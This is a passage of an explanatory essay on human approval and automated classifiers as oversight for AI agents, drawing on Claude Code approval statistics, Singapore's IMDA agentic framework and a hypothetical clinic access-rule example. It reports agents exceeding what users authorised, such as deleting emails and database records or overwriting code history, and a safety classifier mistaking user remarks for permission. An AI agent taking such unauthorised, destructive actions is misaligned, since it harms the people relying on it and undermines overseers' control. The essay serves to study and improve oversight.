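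In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that outside customers had built, 0.8% appeared irreversible. Asking before each of those would mean one question per 125 actions, which is tolerable if the classification is right. But the classification has to consider whether an action's consequences can be undone, as well as the action itself. An administrator can undo a change to the clinic's access rules in seconds, so a simple classifier might let failure A through without a question.

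People approve nearly all the prompts they see. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93% in Claude Code, then 97% in August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve. A plan may be easier to judge than an isolated command because it describes what the agent is trying to achieve.

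### Asking a model instead

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans so that a second model, called a classifier, checks potentially risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers.

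The classifier did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier was therefore better at detecting danger than at determining what the user had authorised, and the clinic needs the second ability.

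This arrangement also removes the human approver from most decisions. If the same company supplies both models, it plays a larger part in any misreading that gets past them, but the deployer remains responsible for choosing the arrangement. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents in January 2026. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks them to limit each agent's permissions, decide who is responsible for what, test and monitor the agent, and inform its users. It accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale and recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints":

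- high-stakes decisions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum price.

Approval requests should be short and clear rather than long logs. For a complex plan, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit it before the agent proceeds. Organisations should also train reviewers to recognise common failures, audit whether their oversight works, and use automated monitoring to catch unusual behaviour. IMDA's May update to its framework added advice and case studies on topics including people's tendency to trust automated systems too much, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

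The January list of checkpoints does not mention guidance that can be read in several ways. The clinic's access rules would probably qualify as high-stakes, so a person would approve them, but nothing on the list would require the intermediary to ask the manager what "looking after" means.

### Steps that add up

Huang objects that people can approve every step at a checkpoint and still miss where the steps lead. A record might contain "forty-seven green lights from a user" without showing that the user never wanted the combined result. Huang acknowledges that Singapore's framework includes permissions, testing and monitoring, but argues that it still depends on people identifying the risky moments before harm accumulates. He makes a similar criticism of the EU AI Act's oversight duty, which does not specify whether people should oversee single operations or the overall outcome.

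The criticism is sound, but Huang's main examples don't illustrate it well. They include the Kiro outage, the deleted emails, and a coding agent that erased 1,206 executives' records from a database. Singapore's checkpoint for permanent deletion would cover the lost records and emails, if the organisation enforced it.

The gradual widening of the clinic's rule is a better example. Suppose each approved change increases the number of staff who can open a patient's record by 10%. After ten changes, the number is about 2.6 times what it was, but a monitor that looks for unusual changes would flag none of them because each one is small.

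Catching gradual growth in access requires a fixed baseline. Shi and colleagues' Progent compares each set of rules only with the last, so it could refer each increase to a reviewer but would not measure the total. The clinic could also compare every new version with the one the manager originally approved, and return to her when access has grown by more than, say, 25%. The right threshold is a matter of judgement, but the reviewer would at least see the total change.

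### Whether approval transfers responsibility

If the manager answers that nurses on cover should not have access, she takes on most of the responsibility for the lockout, because the intermediary explained the choice, she understood it, and she could easily have answered differently. The provider still has to make sure that the rule matches her answer.

An administrator who approves a page of code has not made the decision it contains, even though his name is on the record. Unless he could have recognised the problem, his approval mostly shifts blame to him. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

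A valid approval doesn't cancel anyone else's duties. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable. If a toolmaker knows that users approve 97% of prompts and that testers caught only about one in seven dangerous commands, it cannot reasonably treat a prompt as a sufficient safeguard. This weakens any defence of Kiro based on the fact that it asks for authorisation by default.

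Baum and colleagues argue that principals must still answer to others for what the agent does, even when they are not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On this view, the clinic would owe the patient in failure B an explanation even if its instructions and testing had been reasonable. Such a duty makes it harder for an organisation to end an inquiry by naming the person who clicked "approve", though it does not show that the organisation deserves blame.

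### What makes an approval count

Gaube and colleagues argue that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. They also expect the organisation to provide time, resources and clear responsibilities. Someone reviewing an access rule would need all of these.

| The reviewer needs | Approval means little if | Approval can count if |
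|---|---|---|
| Time | The request expires after ten seconds | He can read the rule and ask the manager about it |
| Relevant information | He sees only code | He sees the manager's sentence, the rule in plain English, and examples of who gains or loses access |
| Authority to refuse | Only his boss can delay the launch | He can hold the rule back himself |
| A real alternative | Refusing would leave every nurse without access | The old rule stays in force, or he can correct the new one |

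When an intermediary asks a person to choose between options, at least one option has to let them avoid the mistake. Otherwise, as the experiment with drone overseers suggested, they may feel responsible for their choice even though no option could have prevented the harm. Repeating the guidance back, as payment agents must do, can help inform the person, but only if the restatement includes the detail that matters.

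Even if all four conditions are met, the reviewer may still miss a fault. The clinic could measure his catch rate by occasionally planting a faulty rule among his requests, much as Anthropic's experiment inserted dangerous commands, and making sure the rule never takes effect. If he approved all 60 planted rules, the clinic could be about 95% confident that his catch rate was below 5%, too low to justify the $5 question. Each planted rule would give him one more request to read, so the clinic would have to spread the test over months.
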